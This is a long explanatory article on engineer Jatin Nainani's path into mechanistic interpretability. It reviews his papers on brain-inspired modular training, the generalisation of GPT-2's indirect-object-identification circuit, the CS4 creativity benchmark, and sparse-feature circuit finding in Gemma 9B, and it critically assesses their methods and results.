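# Jatin Nainani: his path into mechanistic interpretability and his research

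## From engineering in Mumbai to a first interpretability paper, 2019 to January 2024

Jatin Nainani is an engineer and researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. He did a master's degree in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from 2023 to 2025 and works at the chipmaker NVIDIA. He is known mainly for research on circuits in language models and models of proteins. A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts that supposedly carries out a particular task.

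Nainani's CV lists a Bachelor of Technology in electronics and telecommunication engineering from K. J. Somaiya College of Engineering in Mumbai, where he studied from August 2019 to May 2023. Much of what he built there used machine learning. With three other students, Anish Pawar, Gayatri Vijay Patil and Priyanka Hotchandani, he made a navigation aid for blind and visually impaired people. The user wears a smartphone in a virtual-reality headset and a belt with four vibrating motors. Indoors, according to the project page, *Eye of God*, the user speaks the text of a sign, such as one for a hospital ward. When the system recognises that sign nearby, the motor on that side of the belt pulses. A steady vibration warns of other objects. Outdoors, the system plans a route, speaks the directions and gives the angle of each turn in degrees.

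In *Meet the students coding their way to a better world*, Hanson (2021) named the project among the ten finalists of Google's Solution Challenge, a yearly contest for the company's student developer clubs. Her post came out ten days before the final, but Nainani reports on his homepage that the team was one of the three winners. The four students published the design as a conference paper in 2022.

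Nainani also worked on detecting Parkinson's disease from 3D brain scans in the winter of 2021 to 2022, and in February 2022 he completed a certificate course in computational neuroscience from IIT Madras. He lists a paper on a Bitcoin trading assistant in an older résumé. He did two remote internships at AdSkate, a company in Pittsburgh. In the summer of 2022 he sorted multilingual articles into categories, and from January to July 2023 he automated the analysis of video advertisements.

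His last undergraduate preprint, *ZeroSearch* (Nainani, Mazumdar and Sheth, 2023), describes a tool for searching a folder of photographs by typing a word. The tool is designed to avoid running a large object detector on every picture for every search. It picks random pictures until the detector finds one that contains the named object, crops the object out, and ranks the whole folder by similarity to the crop, using image features computed in advance. Nainani and his coauthors tried it on 152 images from the web.

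All of these projects used trained networks as finished components. At UMass Amherst, where he started in August 2023, Nainani began to study how networks work internally. He wrote on his homepage that he wanted an abstract understanding of intelligence, which meant building interpretable networks and drawing analogies from neuroscience. The page still describes his first semester, so it records his interests in 2023, not his present work. His first interpretability paper, finished within months, combined two of those interests.

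### The vocabulary of circuit research

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering a network's internal computations. For example, researchers study how a competent language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

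A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to a later one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final "to" into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

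The logit difference is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a specified wrong one. In an invented example, if the correct answer "Mary" gets 15 and the wrong answer "John" gets 12, the logit difference is 3. A researcher can track how this difference changes when something inside the model changes.

The simplest such change is ablation, which replaces a head's activation (its output on this sentence) with zero or with an average over many sentences. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the model was relying on that head. But Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an argument that zeros and averages put a model into states too far from any it reaches on real inputs. They prefer activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. Here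 the other input could be the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which makes the right answer "John". If copying one head's activation from that run into the original shifts the scores towards "John", that head carries information about who is giving the drink.

A circuit for this task would be a small set of heads and other parts that can perform it with everything else ablated. Faithfulness is the circuit's performance divided by the full model's. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.7, against 3 for the full model, has a faithfulness of 0.9. The ideal is 1. A higher value is no better, because it means the circuit leaves out parts that lower the right answer's score in the full model.

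Heads and neurons can be awkward units for this kind of work because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of thousands. Each feature, called a latent, ideally stands for a single concept. In the example, one latent might be active only where a name appears for the second time. Nainani's first paper deals with neurons, and he took up SAEs later, in the MATS research programme.

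### How ACDC prunes a network

Finding a circuit by hand means running repeated patching experiments and discarding the parts of the model that turn out not to matter. Conmy and colleagues automated this step with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). The researcher still has to choose the behaviour, how finely to divide the model, a set of prompts that produce the behaviour and, for each one, a corrupted version that does not. The result is a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and whose edges are the flows of information between them.

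ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, overwrites what flows along the edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the graph's predictions have moved from those of the full model. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. The algorithm deletes an edge for good if

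KL(full model, graph without the edge) − KL(full model, current graph) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher τ leaves a smaller circuit. Each edge faces its test in a graph that has already lost the edges deleted before it, so the order of testing can affect the result, and Conmy and colleagues saw this happen in one case.

Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that people had already found by hand. One was the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier manual work had identified. A recent survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), credits the algorithm with rediscovering complete circuits without human intervention. That is more generous than the original paper, which reported that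 ACDC tended to miss attention heads that push against the right answer, and that results varied considerably with the metric and the choice of corrupted prompts.

### Training a network to be easier to read

ACDC analyzes a network without changing it. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) proposed changing the network, using a method called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). Neurons in an ordinary artificial network have no location, so shuffling them within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't affect what the network computes. In a brain, long connections require more energy, space and time. The three physicists conjectured that this is why brains are modular, and they penalized long connections in artificial networks in a similar way.

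BIMT gives every neuron a position in space and adds a wiring cost to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of (connection length × |weight|)

There is also a small term for the neurons' biases. The constant λ sets the strength of the wiring penalty. If all connections had the same length, this would be L1 regularisation, a standard penalty that pushes weights towards zero and leaves a sparse network. Making the penalty grow with length favours connections between neighbours. Gradual weight updates can still leave two strongly linked neurons far apart, so about every 200 steps the procedure also swaps each of the most heavily connected neurons with another in its layer if that shortens the wiring. These swaps don't change what the network computes.

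On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, BIMT lowered accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.0%. Networks trained this way split into modules that are visible in a drawing of their connections. Liu added a numerical check in the journal version of *Seeing Is Believing*. BIMT had the highest score on every test problem, using a standard measure of how far a graph divides into groups. Neither result shows that a circuit-finding algorithm would do better on such a network.

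### The January 2024 paper

In his single-author paper *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani set out three rival hypotheses in advance. Modularity might only help people visualise small networks, it might narrow the search for circuits and speed it up, or it might distort the network and make good circuits harder to find.

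He trained five MLPs to classify MNIST digits: an ordinary dense network, one with L1 regularisation alone, one with L1 and the length penalty ("local"), one with L1 and the swaps, and one with all three, which is full BIMT. He then looked in each network for a circuit that detects closed circles and one that detects straight lines. For circles, he paired digits that differ mainly in having a loop, with 8 as the clean input and 3 as the corrupted one, and likewise 6 and 5. For lines, one pair was 4 and 9.

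Nainani's search borrows from ACDC but is simpler. He copied the activation of one neuron at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, measured how close the output came to the clean output, and kept the neurons in each layer that brought it closest. ACDC instead deletes edges one after another from a shrinking graph, so his results give little evidence of how ACDC itself would perform on a modular network.

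He judged the finished circuits by how far their output was from the full network's. He calls this distance logit difference, but it compares all the logits at once, unlike the "Mary minus John" kind, and lower is better. Sparsity runs from 0 to 1, and higher means fewer connections.

| Training | Output distance, circles | Output distance, lines | Search time, circles | Search time, lines | Sparsity, circles |
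|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 93.8 s | 84.5 s | 0.986 |
| L1 + local | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 94.3 s | 86.5 s | 0.982 |
| L1 + swap | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 94.8 s | 86.9 s | 0.963 |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 94.3 s | 86.1 s | 0.955 |
| Dense | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 95.4 s | 86.5 s | 0.864 |

BIMT scores best in every column, and Nainani concluded that it "significantly improves" both the efficiency and the quality of automated circuit discovery. The results support a narrower claim, because by far the largest gap is between the dense network and the other four. Most of the benefit therefore appears with plain L1 regularisation, which has nothing to do with modules. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because an absolute distance depends on the size of a network's outputs, and a penalty on weights can shrink them. A ratio such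 as faithfulness would have avoided this problem.

Of the four regularised networks, BIMT clearly does best on circles. On lines, its advantage over L1 alone is well within the margins of error (1.33 against 1.38). The circle circuits are also close in accuracy on 3s and 8s, at 97.04% for BIMT and 96.08% for L1 alone.

The search speed-up is about 2% over the dense network. The search tries every neuron however few connections it has, which would explain why a sparser network saves so little time. The gain may not even be real. Nainani also timed the networks at ordinary classification, where he expected no difference, and BIMT took 65.77 seconds for 500,000 images while the L1-only network took 64.65. That 1.7% gap has no obvious cause and is almost as large as the search speed-up. The swaps affected training more clearly, raising memory use to roughly one and a half times that of the other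 networks and making training considerably longer.

Nainani computed the margins of error by redrawing samples of 500 images 50 times, so they reflect variation between images. They leave out variation between training runs because he trained only one network per method. This matters for BIMT because when Liu and colleagues added tiny random noise to a network's starting weights in an arithmetic task, much of the final wiring changed. Training several networks per method would have shown whether BIMT's lead on circles came from the method or from one lucky run.

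It is also unclear whether the circle circuit detects circles. The search rewards any neuron that helps to turn a 3 into an 8 or a 5 into a 6, and there are other ways to tell those digits apart. Nainani points out that a circle detector should also respond to 0 and 9, but he reports no test of the finished circuit on those digits.

He acknowledges that the experiment used only one dataset and one simple architecture. He also raises a deeper concern about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Training a network to use fewer connections might make each remaining neuron serve several unrelated functions, and a small circuit of such neurons would be no easier to understand than a large one. The experiment did not measure whether this happened.

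Later work gives the underlying idea some support. *Modular Training of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a different penalty, which discourages interference between clusters of neurons, and reports that the clusters reduce the search space for circuit analysis. The first next step Nainani listed was trying BIMT on transformers. He moved on to transformers in 2024, working with David Jensen, whose guidance he acknowledges in the paper, but the model they studied had not been trained to be modular.

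## Testing a known circuit at UMass Amherst, 2024

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit to explain how GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification. It was probably the best-known circuit in the field, but they had worked it out on prompts that all followed much the same pattern. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) asked what happens to the circuit when the pattern changes. A model that handles a new kind of prompt might be using the same parts in the same way, the same parts in a different way, or other parts altogether.

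Nainani and Sankaran Vaidyanathan contributed equally to the paper. Their coauthors were AJ Yeung, Kartik Gupta and David Jensen. Jensen directs the Knowledge Discovery Laboratory at UMass Amherst and works on machine learning and causal modelling. Circuit research is close to causal modelling because ablation and patching are causal experiments on a network.

### The algorithm and its heads

The circuit supposedly carries out a three-step algorithm:

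1. Find all the names that have appeared in the sentence.
2. Discard every name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the algorithm removes John because that name appears twice, then outputs the remaining name, Mary. No step identifies who is giving and who is receiving. The algorithm works only because the giver's name is always the repeated one in these sentences.

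The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues grouped the 26 by function. The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has come up before. Two other groups add to this signal less directly. Previous token heads at the "and" after the first "John" record that "John" came just before. Induction heads at the second "John" then attend to that "and" and also signal that the name is repeated.

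S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject, here John) use these signals at the final "to" to direct the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. If a researcher ablates the main name movers, backup name movers do the copying. Negative name movers lower the correct name's score.

This account is now so standard that a Claude model named five of the head types from memory, in a transcript reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). That familiarity made the circuit a good one to test, because if even this circuit depended on the wording of the prompts, less studied circuits probably would too.

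### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts in which the right answer also repeats. The indirect object appears twice in a DoubleIO prompt and three times in a TripleIO prompt. An invented DoubleIO example is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to". The right answer is still Mary, but step 2 now discards both names and leaves step 3 with nothing to output. A model that followed the algorithm exactly would favor neither name, so its logit difference would be around zero.

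They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit difference for the full model and for the original circuit with everything else ablated.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Full model's preference for the right name | Circuit's preference for the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 | 97% | 96% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 | 89% | 94% |
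| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 | 77% | 96% |

The percentages follow from the logit differences. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a difference of d makes the right name e^d times as likely as the wrong one. For DoubleIO, e^2.118 is about 8.3, so the right name gets 8.3/9.3, or 89%, of the two names' combined probability. This calculation leaves out every other word the model might produce and assumes the average prompt is typical. The faithfulness for the same row is 2.722 ÷ 2.118, or about 1.29.

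GPT-2 Small doesn't follow the three steps exactly, because it still prefers the right name on both variants. But the repetition reduces the model's logit difference by more than a third on DoubleIO prompts and by almost two thirds on TripleIO prompts.

The circuit's logit difference barely depends on how often Mary appears, and it is slightly higher on TripleIO prompts than on the base prompts. The circuit does better than the full model on prompts that repeat Mary's name, even though its method of discarding repeated names should fail there.

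### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced this to an effect they call S2 Hacking. S2 means the subject's second appearance, the second "John" in the examples.

In the full model, the heads that detect duplicates operate at every position, so on a DoubleIO prompt they find a match at the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The later heads therefore receive a signal against each name, and the two signals partly cancel. This would explain why the full model's preference for Mary weakens when her name repeats.

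The published circuit specifies both which heads matter and where in the sentence each one matters. It includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2. This restriction makes no difference on the base prompts, because no other name repeats.

To test the circuit, the researcher ablates every path outside it. On a DoubleIO prompt, this removes the duplicate-detecting heads' output at the second "Mary" but keeps their output at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads can then detect only John's repetition, so they steer the name movers away from John alone. The name movers copy "Mary" with about as much confidence as on a base prompt. Adding a third "Mary" changes little because the ablation removes that signal too.

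The test therefore gives the circuit the answer. To decide which position counts as S2, the researcher has to know which name is the subject, which is what the model is supposed to determine. Once the ablation has hidden every other repetition, the circuit's task is easier than the full model's.

S2 Hacking is better understood as a fault in the test, though Nainani and colleagues present it as the mechanism that lets the circuit generalise to prompts on which its algorithm should fail. S2 Hacking explains the isolated circuit's high scores, but it can't explain why the intact model still picks Mary, because nothing is ablated in the intact model. The discovery is still the most useful result in the paper, because it shows how a circuit can score well on a new kind of prompt for a reason unrelated to how the model handles that prompt. Any circuit whose definition includes positions carries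 this risk.

### Does the circuit generalise?

The other half of the study was a search for circuits suited to each kind of prompt. All three circuits have the same 26 nodes but differ in their edges, with 110 for base IOI, 120 for DoubleIO and 130 for TripleIO. The added edges are inputs to existing heads. There are ten more for each extra mention of the name, which would fit the same heads reading from one more place in the sentence.

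The TripleIO circuit is much closer to the full model than the original circuit was, falling about a fifth short of it, whereas the original overshot it by 159%. The paper gives the new circuit's faithfulness as 0.778 in a table and 0.79 in the text, while the logit differences in that table give 0.794.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes" surprisingly well. Its parts do, since GPT-2 Small does not seem to switch to a different set of heads when the indirect object repeats, which was a real possibility before the experiment. But the original circuit does not generalize well as an explanation of the model, because an explanation should also predict the model's weaknesses, and this one predicts almost none of the drop from 97% to 77%.

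A circuit can also reuse a head without reusing the same mechanism, because one head can do more than one thing. For example, Wang and colleagues had classed head 2.2 (layer 2, head 2, counting both from zero) as a previous token head, but Nainani and colleagues found that it also has a bias toward the first name in the sentence. The three-step algorithm ignores the order of the names, so it leaves out this part of the circuit's behaviour.

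The 0.90 on base prompts is based on averages over 200 prompts, and a circuit can match a model on average but differ from it on individual sentences. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output was furthest from the full model's, measured by KL divergence. They found that the IOI circuit failed to behave like the model even on ordinary sentences from the original task.

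In an older résumé, Nainani listed the paper as under review for ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In a later CV, he linked only to the preprint and gave no venue, although he gave one for most of his other papers, so ICLR probably did not accept the paper.

### Later evidence on circuits and prompts

Several groups studied the same question in 2026, with more variants and larger models. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made seven versions of the IOI task that differ in complexity (two people or three, for instance), syntax or domain. They found a circuit for each version from 600 prompts and tested it on the prompts of a related version. In GPT-2 Small, six of the seven pairs they compared transferred in only one direction, and one transferred in neither. Across GPT-2 Small and two models with seven or eight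 billion parameters, 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways, 14 one way and 4 not at all.

Rai and colleagues' results are less encouraging than the 2024 paper's, and they also cast doubt on using shared parts to measure generality. Two circuits can evidently share many edges without working on each other's prompts. The study measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Across all four tasks tested, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

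The transfer test, however, counts a failure only when a circuit scores well below the one found on the target prompts. A circuit that scores too high, as the original IOI circuit does on TripleIO prompts, would still pass, so the numbers of successful transfers may be inflated.

A circuit with high faithfulness can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit for both tasks from Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Their version of faithfulness subtracts the score of a model with the whole circuit ablated, so it can be negative. The joint circuit was mostly the two separate circuits combined. A TripleIO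 circuit with a faithfulness of 0.79 could likewise contain more than one way of finding the answer.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence that the model gets right and finds that these circuits cluster by prompt format. GPT-2 uses different circuits for "John and Mary … John gave a drink to" and "Mary and John … John gave a drink to". Head 9.9, one of the name movers, works in both cases but responds to different incoming signals, a difference that a list of heads would not show. Together with head 2.2's preference for the first name, this result suggests that the model's computation depends on name order.

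Differences between circuits can also mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models for a task that requires copying an earlier token from the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers' tests can detect a difference in mechanism, as they did in small networks trained to use two different rules.

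On this evidence, the 10 or 20 extra edges in the DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits don't prove that GPT-2 Small does anything new on those prompts. Makou and colleagues also found that a common testing practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those that the search had rejected.

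The reuse of all 26 heads may also be less surprising than it seemed in 2024. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for individual examples across six tasks and seven models. They found that examples of the same task share most of their components, so they also asked how specific those components are to the task. If the 26 heads are active in many other tasks too, their presence on DoubleIO prompts is weak evidence that an "IOI circuit" has generalised.

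A circuit that reproduces the full model's difficulty with TripleIO prompts, including any sentences on which the model picks John, would be more conclusive. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) sets up this kind of test for the original task, to check whether circuits explain a model's errors. Each pairing of a head and a position has its own on-off switch, and the paper considers 3,574 possible additions to the published IOI circuit. Similar switches could restore the signals from the duplicate-detecting heads at the second and third "Mary", which S2 Hacking removes.

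### The CS4 creativity benchmark

Nainani also worked on a 2024 paper that studied language models through their outputs rather than their internals. From February to May that year he was a graduate student researcher for Amazon in Amherst, and he writes in his older résumé that he led a project there on how more specific prompts affect creative writing and code generation. The story-writing work became a benchmark, *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024), published with partial support from Amazon; he is one of five authors credited with equal contributions. The benchmark is based on the idea that a model can answer a request for a story about a dragon by reworking one from its training data, but has less to copy from as the number of requirements grows. GPT-4 wrote up to 39 constraints for each of 100 story ideas, and six models with about seven billion parameters each revised a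 basic story to satisfy 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 of them. GPT-3.5 then judged the stories' coherence and counted the constraints they met. Going from 7 constraints to 39 cut the share satisfied by about 35% for LLaMA-2 but only about 20% for Gemma, which Atmakuru and colleagues take as a sign that Gemma is more creative. In another model, OLMo, training on human preferences helped a lot with 7 constraints and hardly at all with 31 or 39, as one would expect if such training mainly teaches a model to choose among stories it already knows. The link to creativity is indirect, because a model might also fail because it follows long instructions poorly, and there was no human comparison. A small drop in quality can also mean that the stories were poor to begin with. The basic version of OLMo had the second-smallest drop of the six models but the worst stories at 39 constraints.

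## The MATS training phase and circuits in Gemma 9B, October 2024 to January 2025

In his next project, Nainani looked for circuits made of SAE latents in Gemma 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, far more than GPT-2 Small. The project began in MATS (Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars), a mentored research programme in AI safety. His CV lists him as a research trainee there in October and November 2024.

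MATS trainees are distinct from scholars on the full programme, which MATS describes as a ten-week fellowship in Berkeley. The winter 2024–25 round ran from January 6 to March 14, 2025. Scholars work full time on their own research and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, chose his scholars on a separate schedule, with a training phase beforehand. In the previous year's round, according to MATS, that phase was a month-long remote course ending in a research sprint, and performance in the sprint helped decide who advanced to the research phase. Nainani's CV lists no research-phase role. It gives Berkeley as the location of his traineeship, although the previous year's training was remote.

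On January 10, 2025, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) posted an interim report, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, on the forum LessWrong. They describe it as a continuation of their sprint in Nanda's training phase. The LessWrong profile of the first author, Diego Caples, lists only this report and gives no biography. Co-author Callum McDougall founded ARENA, a training programme for technical AI safety. He writes in his profile that he spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and now works on interpretability at DeepMind. The fourth author used only the handle "rrenaud".

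### Obstacles to larger models

The project started from a method that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They built circuits from SAE latents instead of attention heads and MLPs, keeping the latents whose estimated effect on the model's answer was above a threshold.

This takes a lot of computing resources in a large model because each layer needs three SAEs, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Caples and colleagues calculated that Llama-70B, with 80 layers, would need 240 SAEs. The SAEs usually have more parameters in total than the model they are meant to explain.

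They also objected to what Marks and colleagues call error nodes. An SAE never reproduces its input perfectly, and when a model has many SAEs, their errors accumulate until the model hardly works. Marks and colleagues therefore add each SAE's error back to its output as one extra node, which nobody can interpret. The model then runs normally, but information can pass through the error node without appearing in any latent.

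Error nodes can make bad SAEs look good. The less of the model's activations an SAE reproduces, the more information the error node carries and the fewer latents a circuit seems to need. If an SAE reproduced nothing, the error node would carry everything, and a "circuit" of that node alone would be perfectly faithful.

### Scoring latents one at a time

The third problem was the scoring. Patching the latents one by one would measure their effects exactly, but it takes too long with many thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates the effect from a slope:

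estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇ₐL(m(a))

Here a is the latent's activation on the prompt, a′ is its replacement value, m(a) is the model's output, and L is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference. The symbol ∇ₐ stands for the slope of L as a changes.

The estimate fails when the slope at a is zero. Suppose the logit difference starts at 0 and rises by 1.5 for every unit of a latent's activation until the difference reaches 3, then stays flat. If the latent's activation is 4, replacing it with 0 lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. But the slope at 4 is zero, so the formula gives (0 − 4) × 0 = 0.

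Integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues used, repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from a to a′:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇ₐL(m(a + t(a′ − a))) dt

In the example, the slope is 0 from 4 down to 2 and 1.5 from 2 down to 0. The average is 0.75, and (0 − 4) × 0.75 gives the right answer, −3.

Even if every latent is scored accurately, the resulting circuit can be bad. If either of two latents is enough to produce the right answer, removing just one doesn't change the answer, so both score zero and the threshold discards both. A latent can also score well but be useless in the circuit because it affects the answer only through a later latent that missed the threshold. Caples and colleagues suspected that these "orphaned" latents were the main weakness of integrated gradients. They illustrated the problem with a toy example but had not yet checked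 for it in Gemma. ACDC partly avoids the problem by testing each edge after it has already removed others from the graph, but they considered ACDC too slow.

### Four SAEs and a learned mask

To save computing resources, the team used only four SAEs, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. Each layer passes information to the next through the residual stream, so if only a few latents are kept at one of these four points, the later layers can use only the information in those latents. Four SAEs also introduce little enough error that the team did not need error nodes.

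To choose the latents, they trained a mask. Each latent has a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the circuit replaces the latent's activation with

m × (its activation on this prompt) + (1 − m) × (its average activation)

A value of 1 keeps the latent and a value of 0 ablates it. All the prompts for a task follow one template, so the mask and the averages can differ from one token position to the next. Training adjusts all the mask values together to make this total small:

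(gap between the circuit's and the full model's logit differences) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

A larger λ produces a smaller circuit. The aim is to match the full model's logit difference, so training also penalises a circuit that exceeds that difference, as the published IOI circuit did when the indirect object was repeated.

A strict choice between 0 and 1 has no slope for training to follow. Caples and colleagues used continuous sparsification, a technique that Savarese, Silva and Maire published in 2020 for pruning networks. It starts with a soft mask and gradually hardens it:

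m = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Training learns a number s for each latent, while β grows on a fixed schedule. When β is 1, an s of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.62 and an s of −0.5 gives 0.38, so both latents are partly on and training can still change which ones it keeps. When β reaches 20, the same values of s give 0.99995 and 0.00005, so rounding the mask to 0s and 1s changes almost nothing.

Because the method uses averages, a circuit's size reflects only the latents that account for differences between prompts in the set. Every prompt in the Python tasks, for example, activates latents for "this is Python". As the team explained to a reader, the average already supplies that information, so the circuit can leave those latents out. To do the task at all, the model needs many more latents than the circuit contains.

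### Results on four tasks

Two of the tasks involve predicting the output of Python code. In the dictionary task, the prompt lists names with ages and then looks up one name. The next token should be the start of that person's age or, if the name is missing, "Traceback", the first word of Python's error message. Similarly, in the list task, looking up `scores[8]` in a list of six scores should give "Traceback". According to Caples and colleagues, only models with more than two billion parameters can do these tasks.

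The third task is subject-verb agreement. "The carpenters that the dancers praise" should continue with "are", and the same phrase with "carpenter" should continue with "is". Marks and colleagues had mainly studied this task, which even a model with 70 million parameters can do. The fourth task is IOI. The team expected their method to do badly on it because the known mechanism depends on attention heads and the method looks only at the residual stream.

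On all four tasks, learned masks found more faithful circuits than integrated gradients did with the same number of latents. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents in total. The dictionary task needed more latents than the others, and integrated gradients recovered less than half of the model's performance on it. On subject-verb agreement, the two methods were fairly close.

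The comparison somewhat favours the masks, because they are trained to match the full model's logit difference and faithfulness measures how closely they match it. Integrated gradients is not trained on this target. Training could also select latents that can do the task but that the model doesn't normally use.

Caples and colleagues checked for this with a completeness test, which measures how much the full model loses when the circuit's parts are removed. They took a 55-latent circuit for subject-verb agreement, picked five random subsets of 14 latents, and ablated each subset from both the circuit and the full model. If the model relies on the same latents as the circuit, the logit differences of the two should fall together, and for many of the subsets they did. Ablating all 55 latents reduced the full model's logit difference to zero. This is good evidence that the model uses the circuit,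 though five subsets on one task is a small sample.

They then ablated whole circuits of different sizes from the model, on both subject-verb agreement and the dictionary task. Both methods brought the logit difference close to zero, and integrated gradients sometimes got slightly closer. This could be because the model has several latents with much the same function. Training a mask favors keeping one and dropping the rest, so the others still work after the circuit is ablated.

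The masks were also stable across different values of λ. The team trained ten, and the latents in the smaller circuits nearly always appeared in the larger ones. Training masks on different sets of prompts would have been a harder test of stability.

IOI needed many latents, as expected. A name that appears early in the prompt and is output as the answer has to pass through all four SAEs, so the circuit needs a latent for it in each one, even if the layers in between don't change it. Many of the circuit's latents are therefore for individual names.

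### A bug in Gemma's error detection

The project's most concrete finding was that Gemma's dictionary circuit seemed to depend heavily on latents that are active when a token has appeared before. If the name in the lookup is a repeat, the model gives a number, and otherwise it gives "Traceback". GPT-2 Small uses a similar signal for repeated names in the IOI task. But the latents in Gemma respond to any repeated token, even if it isn't a key in the dictionary.

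This suggested a way to fool the model. In a normal prompt, the dictionary contains `"Ethan": 18`, so `age["Ethan"]` should return 18. Gemma gave the correct first token, "1", a probability of 95.00%. Caples and colleagues then swapped the keys and values, so that the dictionary contained `18: "Ethan"` and looking up "Ethan" caused an error. But the name still appeared twice, and Gemma gave "1" a probability of 66.12% and the correct "Traceback" only 7.80%.

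The team had predicted this failure from the circuit, which is stronger support than an explanation made up afterwards. In his CV, Nainani calls this work red-teaming, which means searching for a system's weaknesses. But swapping the keys and values also makes the dictionary look odd, which alone might confuse the model. The obvious control is to look up a name that appears nowhere in the swapped dictionary. If Gemma then answered "Traceback", the repeated name would be the cause of the failure. Caples and colleagues report no such control and give only one adversarial prompt.

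Gemma probably responds to more than repetition, because the probability of "1" fell by almost 30 percentage points. The second most likely token was a quotation mark, at 10.29%. Lookups in the swapped dictionary return names, which Python prints in quotation marks, so Gemma may have partly detected the change.

The example also gives little evidence about how Gemma finds the right age. Every age in the printed dictionaries is between 11 and 19, so the correct first token is always "1" when the name is present. A model could get these prompts right by checking for a repeated name, without looking up anyone's age.

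### Objections on LessWrong

Several readers questioned how new the method was. One thought it was the same as subnetwork probing, an older way of learning masks that Conmy and colleagues had used as a baseline for ACDC. Subnetwork probing had done about as well as ACDC in that comparison, so the reader asked why masks should do so much better now. Caples and colleagues replied that the earlier comparisons measured overlap with circuits found by hand, while they had measured faithfulness and completeness. They thought most of the difference probably came from using SAE latents as the units. The reader suggested repeating the experiment on neurons, which would have tested that explanation. The team wanted to try it, but cautioned that neurons in the residual stream are not directly comparable to whole heads and MLPs.

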